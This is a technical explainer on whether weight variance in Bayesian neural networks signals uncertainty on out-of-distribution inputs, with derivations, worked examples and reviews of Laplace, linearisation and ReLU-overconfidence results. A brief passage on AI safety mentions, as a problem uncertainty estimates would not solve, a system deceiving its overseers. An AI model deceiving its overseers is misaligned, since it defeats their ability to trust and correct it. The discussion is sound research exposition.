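# Parameter variance and out-of-distribution uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks

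## Background: a distribution over weights and what it is supposed to reveal

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable coefficients, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Even a small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights. Ordinary training looks for a single setting of the weights that fits the training data well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights. "Bayesian network" usually refers to a graphical model, a diagram of variables and the dependencies between them, but here it means a BNN.

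Unlike a single setting of the weights, a distribution over weights has a spread. A common hypothesis is that this spread indicates how uncertain the network is on inputs that differ from its training data. People mean at least three different things by this, and we need some definitions to distinguish them.

### From a prior to a prediction

Write $f(x; w)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on an input $x$, and $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$ for the training data, $n$ inputs with their labels. Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, the distribution over weights that the modeller assumes before seeing any data. Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 19*, a set of university lecture slides, use the common choice of a Gaussian centred on zero:

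$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(w; 0, \eta I).$$

The number $\eta$ sets how far from zero a weight may plausibly lie, and in practice each layer usually gets its own. The second ingredient is the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels if a particular setting of the weights were right:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid f(x_i; w)).$$

Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

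$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $w$ and only makes the total probability equal one. Posterior spread, or parameter variance, is how much weights sampled from the posterior differ from one another.

To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a BNN averages the predictions of all possible networks and gives each its posterior probability as its share. In practice a program draws $K$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_K$ from the posterior and averages those:

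$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid f(x^*; w))\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y^* \mid f(x^*; w_k)).$$

Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, regards this averaging as what makes a method Bayesian, more than the prior or Bayes' theorem. Ordinary regularised training also has a prior hidden in it. It finds roughly the MAP solution, the single weight setting with the highest posterior density,

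$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w)\right],$$

and with a Gaussian prior the second term is the familiar penalty on large weights. But it then stakes every prediction on $\hat{w}$, as though the posterior were a spike at that point. If the posterior really is that narrow, little is lost. Wilson's case for BNNs rests on the opposite situation: modern networks have so many weights that the data leave many quite different settings in play.

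Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of practical size. Researchers approximate the integral by computationally intensive sampling from the posterior (Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC), fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior (variational inference), switching off random units at prediction time (dropout), or training several networks from different random starts (deep ensembles). A bad result with any of these methods could therefore be due to either the hypothesis or the approximation.

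### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is so blurred that no amount of further training would settle what it shows. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data do not determine which function from images to labels is correct, and more data could reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty is obviously relevant to unfamiliar inputs.

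Entropy puts a number on both. For a prediction that gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy in bits is $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$. It is zero for a certain prediction and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of one bit at (0.5, 0.5). The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

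The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual sampled networks, and it represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It equals the average divergence of the networks' predictions from their mean prediction, and it is zero exactly when all the networks agree. It is one measure of predictive disagreement, which is how much the sampled networks' outputs differ on a given input.

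Two sampled classifiers are enough to show the difference. The first two rows below have the same average, so a user who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart.

| Outputs of the two networks | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
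| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first pair behaves as two good classifiers should on a picture too blurred to classify. The second pair disagrees, though each member is nearly certain. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that predictive entropy, a common score for uncertainty, mixes the two sources of uncertainty and so cannot separate an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one. Two networks that extrapolate in the same way to an input far from the training data produce exactly the numbers in the last row. This case is dangerous because neither entropy nor mutual information shows that the input is unfamiliar.

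For regression, where the output is a number, variances replace entropies. The variance of a prediction is the variance of $f(x; w)$ across sampled networks plus the average variance of the noise. The covariance of the weights affects only the first term.

The mutual information measures only uncertainty about the weights of a network whose architecture and noise model the modeller has already fixed. Those assumptions may be wrong, and D'Angelo and Henning note that a distribution over weights does not capture this further source of epistemic uncertainty.

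### Unfamiliar inputs, and a score for detecting them

As a working definition, D'Angelo and Henning call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is improbable under the distribution $p(x)$ of the training inputs or lies outside its support. No agreed mathematical definition exists. Most detection methods start from an intuitive idea of an outlier and define OOD only implicitly, by what they flag. Without an explicit definition, nobody can prove that a detector will work.

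The definition is also an awkward fit for a BNN classifier, which models $p(y \mid x)$, the labels given the inputs, and contains no model of $p(x)$. Any information it contains about which inputs are common is indirect and comes from how the training points constrained the weights. Modeling $p(x)$ itself would be a more natural way to detect improbable inputs.

Unfamiliar inputs can be of two quite different kinds. Some have no correct label among those available. *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, an overview on an online forum, gives the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that then receives a picture of a giraffe. The best response is to reject the input. Other inputs, such as a badly blurred photograph of a dog, still have a correct label, and the classifier's confidence should fall in step with its accuracy. Blurring is a case of covariate shift, in which the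 distribution of inputs changes but the relation of labels to inputs stays the same. A method may do well at one of these tasks and poorly at the other.

For the first task, the usual yardstick is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector assigns each input a score $s(x)$, higher for more suspicious inputs. The AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input outranks a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

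$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{ood}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(x_{\text{ood}}) = s(x_{\text{in}})\big).$$

Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a familiar input with an OOD input, and the OOD input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order of the scores counts, a BNN whose disagreement is tiny everywhere can still reach 1 if its disagreement is slightly larger on OOD inputs. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the network's stated confidence is right.

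### The idea and its origins

The hypothesis rests on the intuition that training data constrain a network only at and near the training inputs. Many settings of the weights fit those inputs about equally well but can give different answers elsewhere. Networks sampled from the posterior should therefore agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Wilson argues that more functions remain consistent with the observations as one moves further from the data, so epistemic uncertainty should grow.

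MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, included error bars on the weights and on the output among the things his framework provides. Thodberg, in an early account of that framework, places these on separate levels of inference, one that makes predictions with error bars for new inputs and another that estimates the weights and their uncertainties. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, developed Monte Carlo sampling of the posterior and studied what priors over weights imply when a network is infinitely wide. The introduction to *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015) describes the basic promise of Bayesian methods, which is to carry uncertainty about the parameters into the predictions.

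*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) made it practical to learn a distribution over weights with ordinary training. Its algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, which only doubles the number of parameters. The paper fitted both an ordinary network and a BNN to noisy points from a wavy curve, a rising straight line plus two sine waves of different frequencies. Where there were no data, the ordinary network gave a single extrapolation and its variance shrank to zero, while the BNN's range of predictions widened. The picture is persuasive and has probably done as much as any argument to win support for the hypothesis, but it shows one curve with a single input dimension. "Far from the data" has a plain meaning there, but not for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

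As recently as 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah) called BNNs a promising basis for OOD detection because they represent epistemic uncertainty explicitly.

D'Angelo and Henning doubt that this follows, and a thought experiment shows why. If a model class contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generates data on a bounded region, then the data identify $g$ and the posterior rules out $h$. No disagreement remains anywhere, so there is no OOD signal even though the Bayesian inference is correct. A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so one would expect some disagreement to remain outside the data, but how much, and where, depends on which functions the prior favours. Wilson would not dispute this, since he also holds that the prior that matters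 is the one in function space, the space of input-output functions that the weights produce.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

The intuition concerns the outputs of sampled networks. Talk of parameter variance concerns the weights. Let $V = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(w_j)$ be the total variance of the weights under the posterior, and let $U(x)$ be the predictive disagreement on input $x$, measured by mutual information or, in regression, by the variance of $f(x; w)$. The hypothesis can then mean any of the following:

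1. The claim across inputs: for one posterior, $U(x)$ is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
2. The claim across posteriors: of two trained models, the one with the larger $V$ has the larger uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.
3. The claim across weights: the individual weights with high $\mathrm{Var}(w_j)$ show what the network does not know.

Only the claim across inputs matches the intuition directly. $V$ is a property of the trained model and does not depend on the input $x$, so it cannot by itself rank inputs. A detector that used $V$ as its score would give every input the same score, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

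A model with one weight, $f(x; w) = wx$, illustrates this relation. Suppose the posterior puts half its probability on $w = 0.9$ and half on $w = 1.1$, a variance of 0.01. The two sampled models differ by 0.2 at $x = 1$ and by 2 at $x = 10$, and they agree at $x = 0$. The parameter variance is the same in all three cases, but in this model the output depends more strongly on the weight as $x$ gets farther from zero, wherever the training data were. If all the training inputs lay near 10, the sampled models would disagree more on those inputs than on unfamiliar ones near zero.

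Others have made the same distinction between a property of the model and a property of an input. Blundell and colleagues contrast randomness in a network's hidden units, which can express uncertainty about one observation, with randomness in its weights, which expresses uncertainty about which network is appropriate. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures the shape of a network's internal connections and defines two uncertainties for it, one for a given input and model together and one for the model alone.

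A wider posterior plausibly means more disagreement among sampled networks when the architecture and prior are fixed and only the amount of data changes. As data are added, the posterior usually narrows and the sampled networks agree more. Blundell and colleagues rely on this when they use sampled weights to make a learning agent explore. The agent's choices vary a great deal at first and become more predictable as it gathers experience. The inference is much less reliable between models of different design. In a network that computes $f(x; w) = w_1 w_2 x$, the settings (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 2) all give $6x$. A posterior spread over these three has a large parameter variance, but its samples agree on every input. Real networks have many such redundancies; for example, exchanging two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged.

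One practical use of comparing variances across weights is deciding which weights need a distribution. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger and Nalisnick kept a distribution over a small fraction of the weights and fixed the rest at the MAP solution. They chose the weights with the largest variances because, under the simplifying assumption that the weights are independent, this choice stays closest to the full posterior. That is a reasonable target, but it does not establish that a high-variance weight matters for any given prediction. Blundell and colleagues had done nearly the opposite. They ranked the weights of a trained digit classifier by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and deleted the lowest-ranked, whose spread is large relative to their mean. With 75% of the weights removed, the test error was still 1.24%. The two results are compatible because the first concerns absolute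 variance and the second relative variance, and because accuracy on ordinary digits does not measure uncertainty on unusual ones. But some of the weights that the first method keeps for their uncertainty could be ones that the second would delete as noise.

### Why people working on AI safety took an interest

A system that could recognise the limits of its competence would be useful well beyond image classification. *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* connects this ability to a central worry in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The worry is that an agent trained in one environment may respond to a different one with extreme or dangerous actions. The overview also considers giving an agent a distribution over reward functions instead of a single learned one, which might make it less prone to exploit the errors of any one function.

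Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a defence of Bayesian methods in deep learning, add that a model with reliable uncertainty could hand a difficult case to a human expert, and that language models that give wrong answers with great confidence need something of the kind. Both uses depend on the claim across inputs, because a monitor has to decide about each case, and knowing that the model has a wide posterior does not help it do so.

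The forum overview is itself lukewarm about BNNs. Its author finds that they often handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary networks do, but not nearly as well as one would want, and that Bayesian methods tend to be years behind the state of the art because they require so much computation. A warning signal would also not solve the problems the author considers most serious in the long run, such as a system that deceives its overseers. The author recommends that perhaps fewer than 1% of alignment researchers work on Bayesian machine learning, as a hedge in case the current approach to deep learning breaks down.

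## Theory: how variance in the weights becomes variance in a prediction

When a model's output is linear in its weights, the posterior covariance gives the predictive disagreement $U(x)$ exactly, and the formula already shows most of the ways this uncertainty estimate succeeds or fails in neural networks.

### The linear case

Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into $d$ features, $\phi(x) = (\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_d(x))$, and outputs their weighted sum, $f(x; w) = w^\top \phi(x)$. Let the posterior have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variances of the individual weights, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of weights. The output of a sampled model differs from the average output by $(w - \mu)^\top \phi(x)$. Squaring this difference and averaging over the posterior gives

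$$U(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x) = \sum_j \phi_j(x)^2\, \mathrm{Var}(w_j) + 2 \sum_{j<k} \phi_j(x)\, \phi_k(x)\, \mathrm{Cov}(w_j, w_k).$$

Each weight's variance contributes to the prediction's variance in proportion to the square of the feature that the weight multiplies. The total variance $V$ counts all the weights' variances equally and omits the covariances.

To find $\Sigma$, give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\eta$, and let the labels carry Gaussian noise of known variance $s^2$. The log posterior is then a quadratic function of the weights, and its curvature gives the inverse of $\Sigma$:

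$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\eta} I + \frac{1}{s^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\, \phi(x_i)^\top.$$

Each training point adds certainty only along its own feature vector. The width of this posterior does not depend on the labels, so it is just as narrow when they contradict one another as when they agree.

For example, a model might have two weights, with the two coordinates of the input as its features. If $\eta = 1$, $s^2 = 1$, and ten training points each lie at $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, the data raise the first diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ from 1 to 11 and leave the second at 1. The posterior variances are then 1/11 and 1, and $V$ is about 1.09.

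| Input | Distance to nearest training point | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0, 0.2) | 1.02 | 0.04 |

The sampled models' predictions vary more at $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ than at a training point, as the claim across inputs implies. But the variance is smaller at $(3, 0)$ than at $(0, 1)$, even though $(3, 0)$ is farther from the data, because the data constrained the weight that the prediction at $(3, 0)$ depends on. At $(0, 0.2)$ the claim fails because the features are small, as it does in the one-weight model $f(x; w) = wx$.

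We now add a third weight, with the same prior, on a feature that is zero for all ten training points. The data don't constrain this weight, so its posterior equals its prior and $V$ rises by 1, to 2.09. The weight has no effect on predictions for inputs where the feature is zero, but it adds 1 to the variance of the prediction for a new input where the feature is 1. This higher variance helps flag the input as unfamiliar, as expected under the hypothesis. An unconstrained weight therefore helps with detection only if unfamiliar inputs activate its feature.

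The same models provide a counterexample to the claim across posteriors. If the three-weight model is instead trained on ten points at $(0, \pm 1)$, again with the third feature at zero, its total variance is 2.09, nearly twice the original two-weight model's 1.09. But on the input $(0, 3)$, which neither model has seen, its prediction has a variance of 0.82, compared with 9 for the two-weight model.

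The claim does hold under the stricter condition that model A's posterior is at least as wide as model B's in every direction, meaning that $\Sigma_A - \Sigma_B$ has no negative eigenvalue. A's predictions then vary at least as much as B's on every input. In a linear model with fixed features and noise, this happens when B's training set contains all of A's and more, since each extra point adds to $\Sigma^{-1}$, or when the models differ only in that A has the larger prior variance. Predictive variance then rises on familiar inputs too, so a wider posterior need not be better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

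What $V$ measures becomes plainer with a quantity from MacKay's framework, the effective number of parameters $\gamma$, which *Bayesian Neural Networks*, a set of interactive teaching notes, explains with a two-weight network. It counts the directions in weight space that the data determine, as opposed to the prior:

$$\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + 1/\eta},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the data term in $\Sigma^{-1}$. A direction that the data pin down contributes nearly 1, and one that they leave alone contributes 0. Rearranging gives $V = \eta\,(d - \gamma)$. In the two-weight example $\gamma$ is 10/11 and $V = 2 - 0.91 = 1.09$, as before. So total parameter variance is the prior variance times the number of directions that the data left open. In a model with far more weights than data it is close to $\eta d$, and it then describes the modeller's choice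 of size and prior more than anything that happened in training.

Covariances matter as much as variances. Suppose two weights act on the same feature, $f(x; w) = (w_1 + w_2)\,x$, with unit priors, unit noise and ten training points at $x = \pm 1$. The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. Each weight has a posterior variance of 0.52, but their covariance is $-0.48$, so the prediction at $x = 1$ has a variance of only 0.10. Adding the two variances as if the weights were independent would give 1.05, about eleven times too much. This example is a problem for the claim across weights, because both weights look very uncertain even though the model's output is well determined for every moderate $x$.

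### Linearising a neural network

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but close to a given setting $\hat{w}$ it behaves as though it were. Let $J(x)$ be the row of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at $\hat{w}$. Then

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; \hat{w}) + J(x)\,(w - \hat{w}), \qquad U(x) \approx J(x)\, \Sigma\, J(x)^\top.$$

The derivatives have taken the place of the features. If $q_i$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_i$ are now its eigenvalues, the variance is $\sum_i \lambda_i\, (J(x)\, q_i)^2$. Each term is the posterior variance in one direction times the squared sensitivity of the output at $x$ to a change in that direction. Networks sampled from the posterior therefore disagree about an unfamiliar image only if its output depends on some combination of weights that the training data constrained weakly. If the network processes a strange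 image in much the same way as a familiar one, the two have similar derivatives and similar variances, however different they look.

$\Sigma$ usually comes from the Laplace approximation, which MacKay used. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP solution and takes the covariance from the curvature of the log posterior at that point. The linearised formula is accurate only if the weights vary little enough for the network to stay close to linear in them, because the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the distance from $\hat{w}$. The formula can underestimate or overestimate the variance. For $f(x; w) = w_1 w_2 x$, linearised at $\hat{w} = (0, 0)$, both derivatives are zero, so the formula gives a variance of zero, while the true variance with independent unit-variance weights is $x^2$. For $f(x; w) = \tanh(wx)$, linearised at $\hat{w} = 0$ with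 unit variance, the formula gives 100 at $x = 10$, but the true variance cannot exceed 1 because the output lies between $-1$ and 1.

With a Laplace posterior, linearising the network often gives better predictions than running sampled weights through the real network. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, trace this to the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation, the usual shortcut for computing the curvature. It drops the network's second derivatives, which amounts to assuming that the network is linear in its weights. The resulting posterior belongs to the linearised model, so they argue that the predictions should come from that model too.

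Immer and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter model, $f(x; w, b) = 5\tanh(wx + b)$, and labels that switch from one class to the other at $x = 0$. They drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared them with the Laplace Gaussian. Because the true posterior is skewed and the Gaussian is symmetric, part of the Gaussian covers weights that have almost no probability under the true posterior. When they put samples from that region through the original network, some of the predictions were badly wrong even on the training data, and including them in the average produced a poor fit. The linearised predictions from the same Gaussian closely resembled the Monte Carlo result. Predictions from weights sampled from an approximate posterior can therefore disagree because the approximation is bad, even where the data leave little uncertainty.

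Linearising around one solution also misses any other solutions. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied how much this can matter by restricting the inner layers to a finite list of settings. For each setting, the last layer is a linear model whose predictive variance has the closed form above. The full prediction is then a weighted mixture of Gaussians, one per setting. They constructed 1,000 inner settings with the same training error, without relying on the symmetries that leave the function unchanged. At new inputs, many of the settings gave different predictions, and the mixture had several separate peaks. The mixture's variance is the average variance within the components plus the variance between their means, and a formula centred on one solution can only supply a within-component part. The prior in these experiments was artificial.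 For their first set of tests, Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill in the gaps between the peaks, but they note that an approximation built on one good setting would still understate the uncertainty.

### Different weights, same function

The redundancy of $f(x; w) = w_1 w_2 x$ takes several forms in real networks, and each makes raw variance harder to interpret.

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, between layers. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves every output unchanged. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) uses the smallest possible example, $f(x; w) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$. Suppose both weights have a posterior variance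 of 0.01, and we rescale every sample with $c = 10$. The variance of $w_2$ becomes 1 and that of $w_1$ becomes 0.0001. Their sum, $V$, rises about fiftyfold, from 0.02 to about 1, although every sampled function stays the same.

The rescaled samples no longer come from the posterior under the original prior, but they do come from the posterior under a prior rescaled in the same way, and the data don't favour either prior. Similarly, recording an input in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times as large, the matching weight 100 times as small and the variance of that weight 10,000 times as small. Comparing $V$ between two networks means little unless they share all these conventions.

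Rescaling also affects the Laplace approximation itself. As Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017, the curvature of the training loss depends on which of the equivalent weight settings the optimiser happened to reach. Give the two-weight ReLU network one training input, $x = 1$, with unit prior and noise variances. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ compute the same function. Applying the Gauss-Newton formula at each gives:

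| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Total variance $V$ | Variance of the prediction at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (0.1, 10) | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The prediction is more uncertain in the setting with the smaller total variance. Regularisation would normally steer an optimiser away from a pair as lopsided as $(0.1, 10)$, so the effect should be milder in practice, but Roy and colleagues note that it can make the Laplace approximation unstable.

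Permutation is a second symmetry: swapping hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the network's function. In a layer of $K$ units, each peak of the posterior is therefore one of $K!$ identical copies. For example, if the data fix the incoming weights of two hidden units at about 5 and $-5$, an approximation that covers only one copy might give each weight a variance of 0.01. The exact posterior covers both copies, so each weight is near 5 half the time and near $-5$ the other half, and its variance is 25.01. The exact posterior has a much larger $V$ than the approximation but makes the same predictions.

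This is a problem for the claim across weights in particular. The usual Gaussian prior and the likelihood are both symmetric across the hidden units in a layer, so the exact posterior is too. In a fully connected layer, the weights from any one input coordinate to the hidden units therefore all have the same exact posterior variance, and none of them can stand out as the place where the network lacks information. Differences between units appear only in approximations that stay near one copy. These differences may still be useful, for pruning for example, but they depend partly on where the approximation settled.

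Flat directions are a more general problem. A network with ten million weights and 50,000 training images in ten classes has at most 500,000 outputs to match. To first order, at least 9.5 million independent directions in weight space are therefore flat, meaning that moving along them leaves every training output unchanged. Roy and colleagues split the Laplace covariance into flat and non-flat directions. In a direction where the data term has eigenvalue $\lambda > 0$, the posterior variance is $1/(\lambda + 1/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the prior variance. In a flat direction, the posterior variance is $\eta$, regardless of how much the network has learned.

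Yet flat directions differ in how they affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Along a rescaling direction the whole function stays fixed, so $J(x)$ has no component in that direction for any $x$, and variance along it adds nothing to the predictive variance in the linearised formula. Other flat directions leave the outputs fixed only on the training inputs and can change them elsewhere. The hypothesis depends on variance in these other directions, but $V$ includes variance in both kinds.

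Miani's doctoral thesis (2026), *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, takes this distinction to its limit. It proposes a posterior with variance 1 in every direction that is flat on the training data and variance 0 in all the others. $U(x)$ is then the squared length of the component of $J(x)$ orthogonal to the training inputs' derivatives. $V$ is the number of flat directions, so two networks with equally many have the same $V$, even if $U(x)$ on OOD inputs is large for one and close to zero for the other. Miani calls the Bayesian assumptions behind this posterior "arguably extreme", but reports state-of-the-art OOD detection with it on large models. If that result holds up, a detector doesn't need precise variances for individual weights as long as it has the right directions.

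Flat directions also explain why sampling from a Laplace posterior often spoils the fit. They are flat only to first order, so a long enough straight step along one leaves the curved set of weights that give the same function. In the two-weight network at $(1, 1)$, the direction $(1, -1)$ is flat because the product $w_1 w_2$ does not change to first order. Under a unit prior, a step of one standard deviation in this direction leads to about $(1.71, 0.29)$, where the product is 0.5 and the output on the training input has halved. The linearised model's output does not change along this direction, so it keeps its fit.

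Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network of fixed size on more data, which leaves fewer flat directions. The fit of the sampled networks improved. They also built a sampler that takes many small steps and recomputes the flat directions as it goes, which consistently improved the fit in their experiments.

### Inputs far from the training data

Under the linear formula, predictions should become very uncertain far from the training data, because the features grow and the variance grows with their square. For classifiers, this growth in variance is not enough to make predictions very uncertain, because the network's outputs grow too.

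Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, analysed ordinary networks with a single setting of the weights. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If almost any input $x$ is scaled to $\delta x$ with ever larger $\delta$, it therefore eventually enters a region and stays there, and every class score then changes linearly with $\delta$. Unless two classes have the same linear part, one score's lead over the others grows without limit, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives that class a probability that tends to 1.

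Rescaling all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help because the gap still grows without limit. The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that a network of radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on the training points that fade to zero with distance, approaches equal probabilities for all classes as inputs move away from the training data. They also note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an input therefore cannot move arbitrarily far from a real photograph.

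What changes if the weights have a distribution? Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, answered this for two classes and a Gaussian over the weights. With two classes the network outputs a single score, the logit $a$, and the probability of class 1 is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. If the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across sampled networks, the average probability has no closed form, but a standard replacement of $\sigma$ by the cumulative normal distribution, the probit approximation, gives

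$$p(y = 1 \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \sigma\!\left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}} \right).$$

A larger variance moves the probability towards one half. In the outermost region, $m$ and the derivatives $J(\delta x)$ both grow in proportion to $\delta$, so $v = J \Sigma J^\top$ grows with $\delta^2$ and its square root with $\delta$. The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and the confidence approaches a limit below 1.

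Suppose the logit has mean $2\delta$ and standard deviation $\delta$. The fraction becomes $2\delta / \sqrt{1 + \pi \delta^2 / 8}$, which tends to $2\sqrt{8/\pi} \approx 3.19$ as $\delta$ grows. The confidence therefore rises from 84% at $\delta = 1$ towards $\sigma(3.19)$, which is about 96%. This limit is better than 100% but far from the 50% that total ignorance would call for.

The exact limit is slightly higher. Far from the data, almost every sampled logit is hugely positive or hugely negative, so each sampled network gives a probability very close to 0 or 1. The average probability is then the share of networks that predict class 1, which is 97.7% when the mean of the logit is two standard deviations above zero. Disagreement between the networks keeps growing with distance when measured by the variance of the logit, but the mutual information, which measures disagreement in the predicted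 classes, levels off at 0.16 bits out of a possible 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues turned this into a bound. If only the last layer has a distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the confidence at infinite distance is at most

$$\sigma\!\left( \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) / 8}} \right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The bound for a distribution over all the layers has the same form, with an additional factor for how strongly the weights influence the slope of the function. Both use the linearised network and the probit approximation.

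The bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction where the posterior is narrowest, but not on the total variance $V$. In the two-weight example, where the covariance has eigenvalues 1/11 and 1, setting $\mu = (1, 0)$ gives a bound of 99.5%, and the confidence approaches this bound as the input moves farther out along the first axis. Raising the second eigenvalue from 1 to 100 multiplies $V$ by more than ninety but does not change the bound.

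A modeller who wants lower confidence far from the training data can raise the prior variance, which widens $\Sigma$ in every direction. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, with the MAP solution held fixed, this lowers confidence on every input, including the training data. They therefore had to compromise, and picked the prior variance that gave high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on images of random noise. The width of their posterior thus depended partly on examples of the out-of-distribution inputs it was supposed to detect.

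In their two-class tests, they multiplied noise images by 100, which puts them far outside the range of real pixels. The ordinary networks averaged at least 98.8% confidence on these images. With a Laplace approximation on the last layer alone, average confidence dropped to between 51% and 68%, and the AUROC against real test images was at least 0.93. With ten classes and noise scaled by 2,000, the results were mixed. The last-layer method gave an AUROC of 1.00 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, confidence on the noise remained at 99.9% and the AUROC was only 0.10, far worse than guessing. A Gaussian over all the layers that kept some of the correlations between weights raised the AUROC to 0.97. The two-class theorem does not cover this case, and an upper bound just below 100% would permit such high confidence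 anyway.

The gains were small on unfamiliar images of ordinary brightness. When the network trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964, but the all-layer version lowered it to 0.948.

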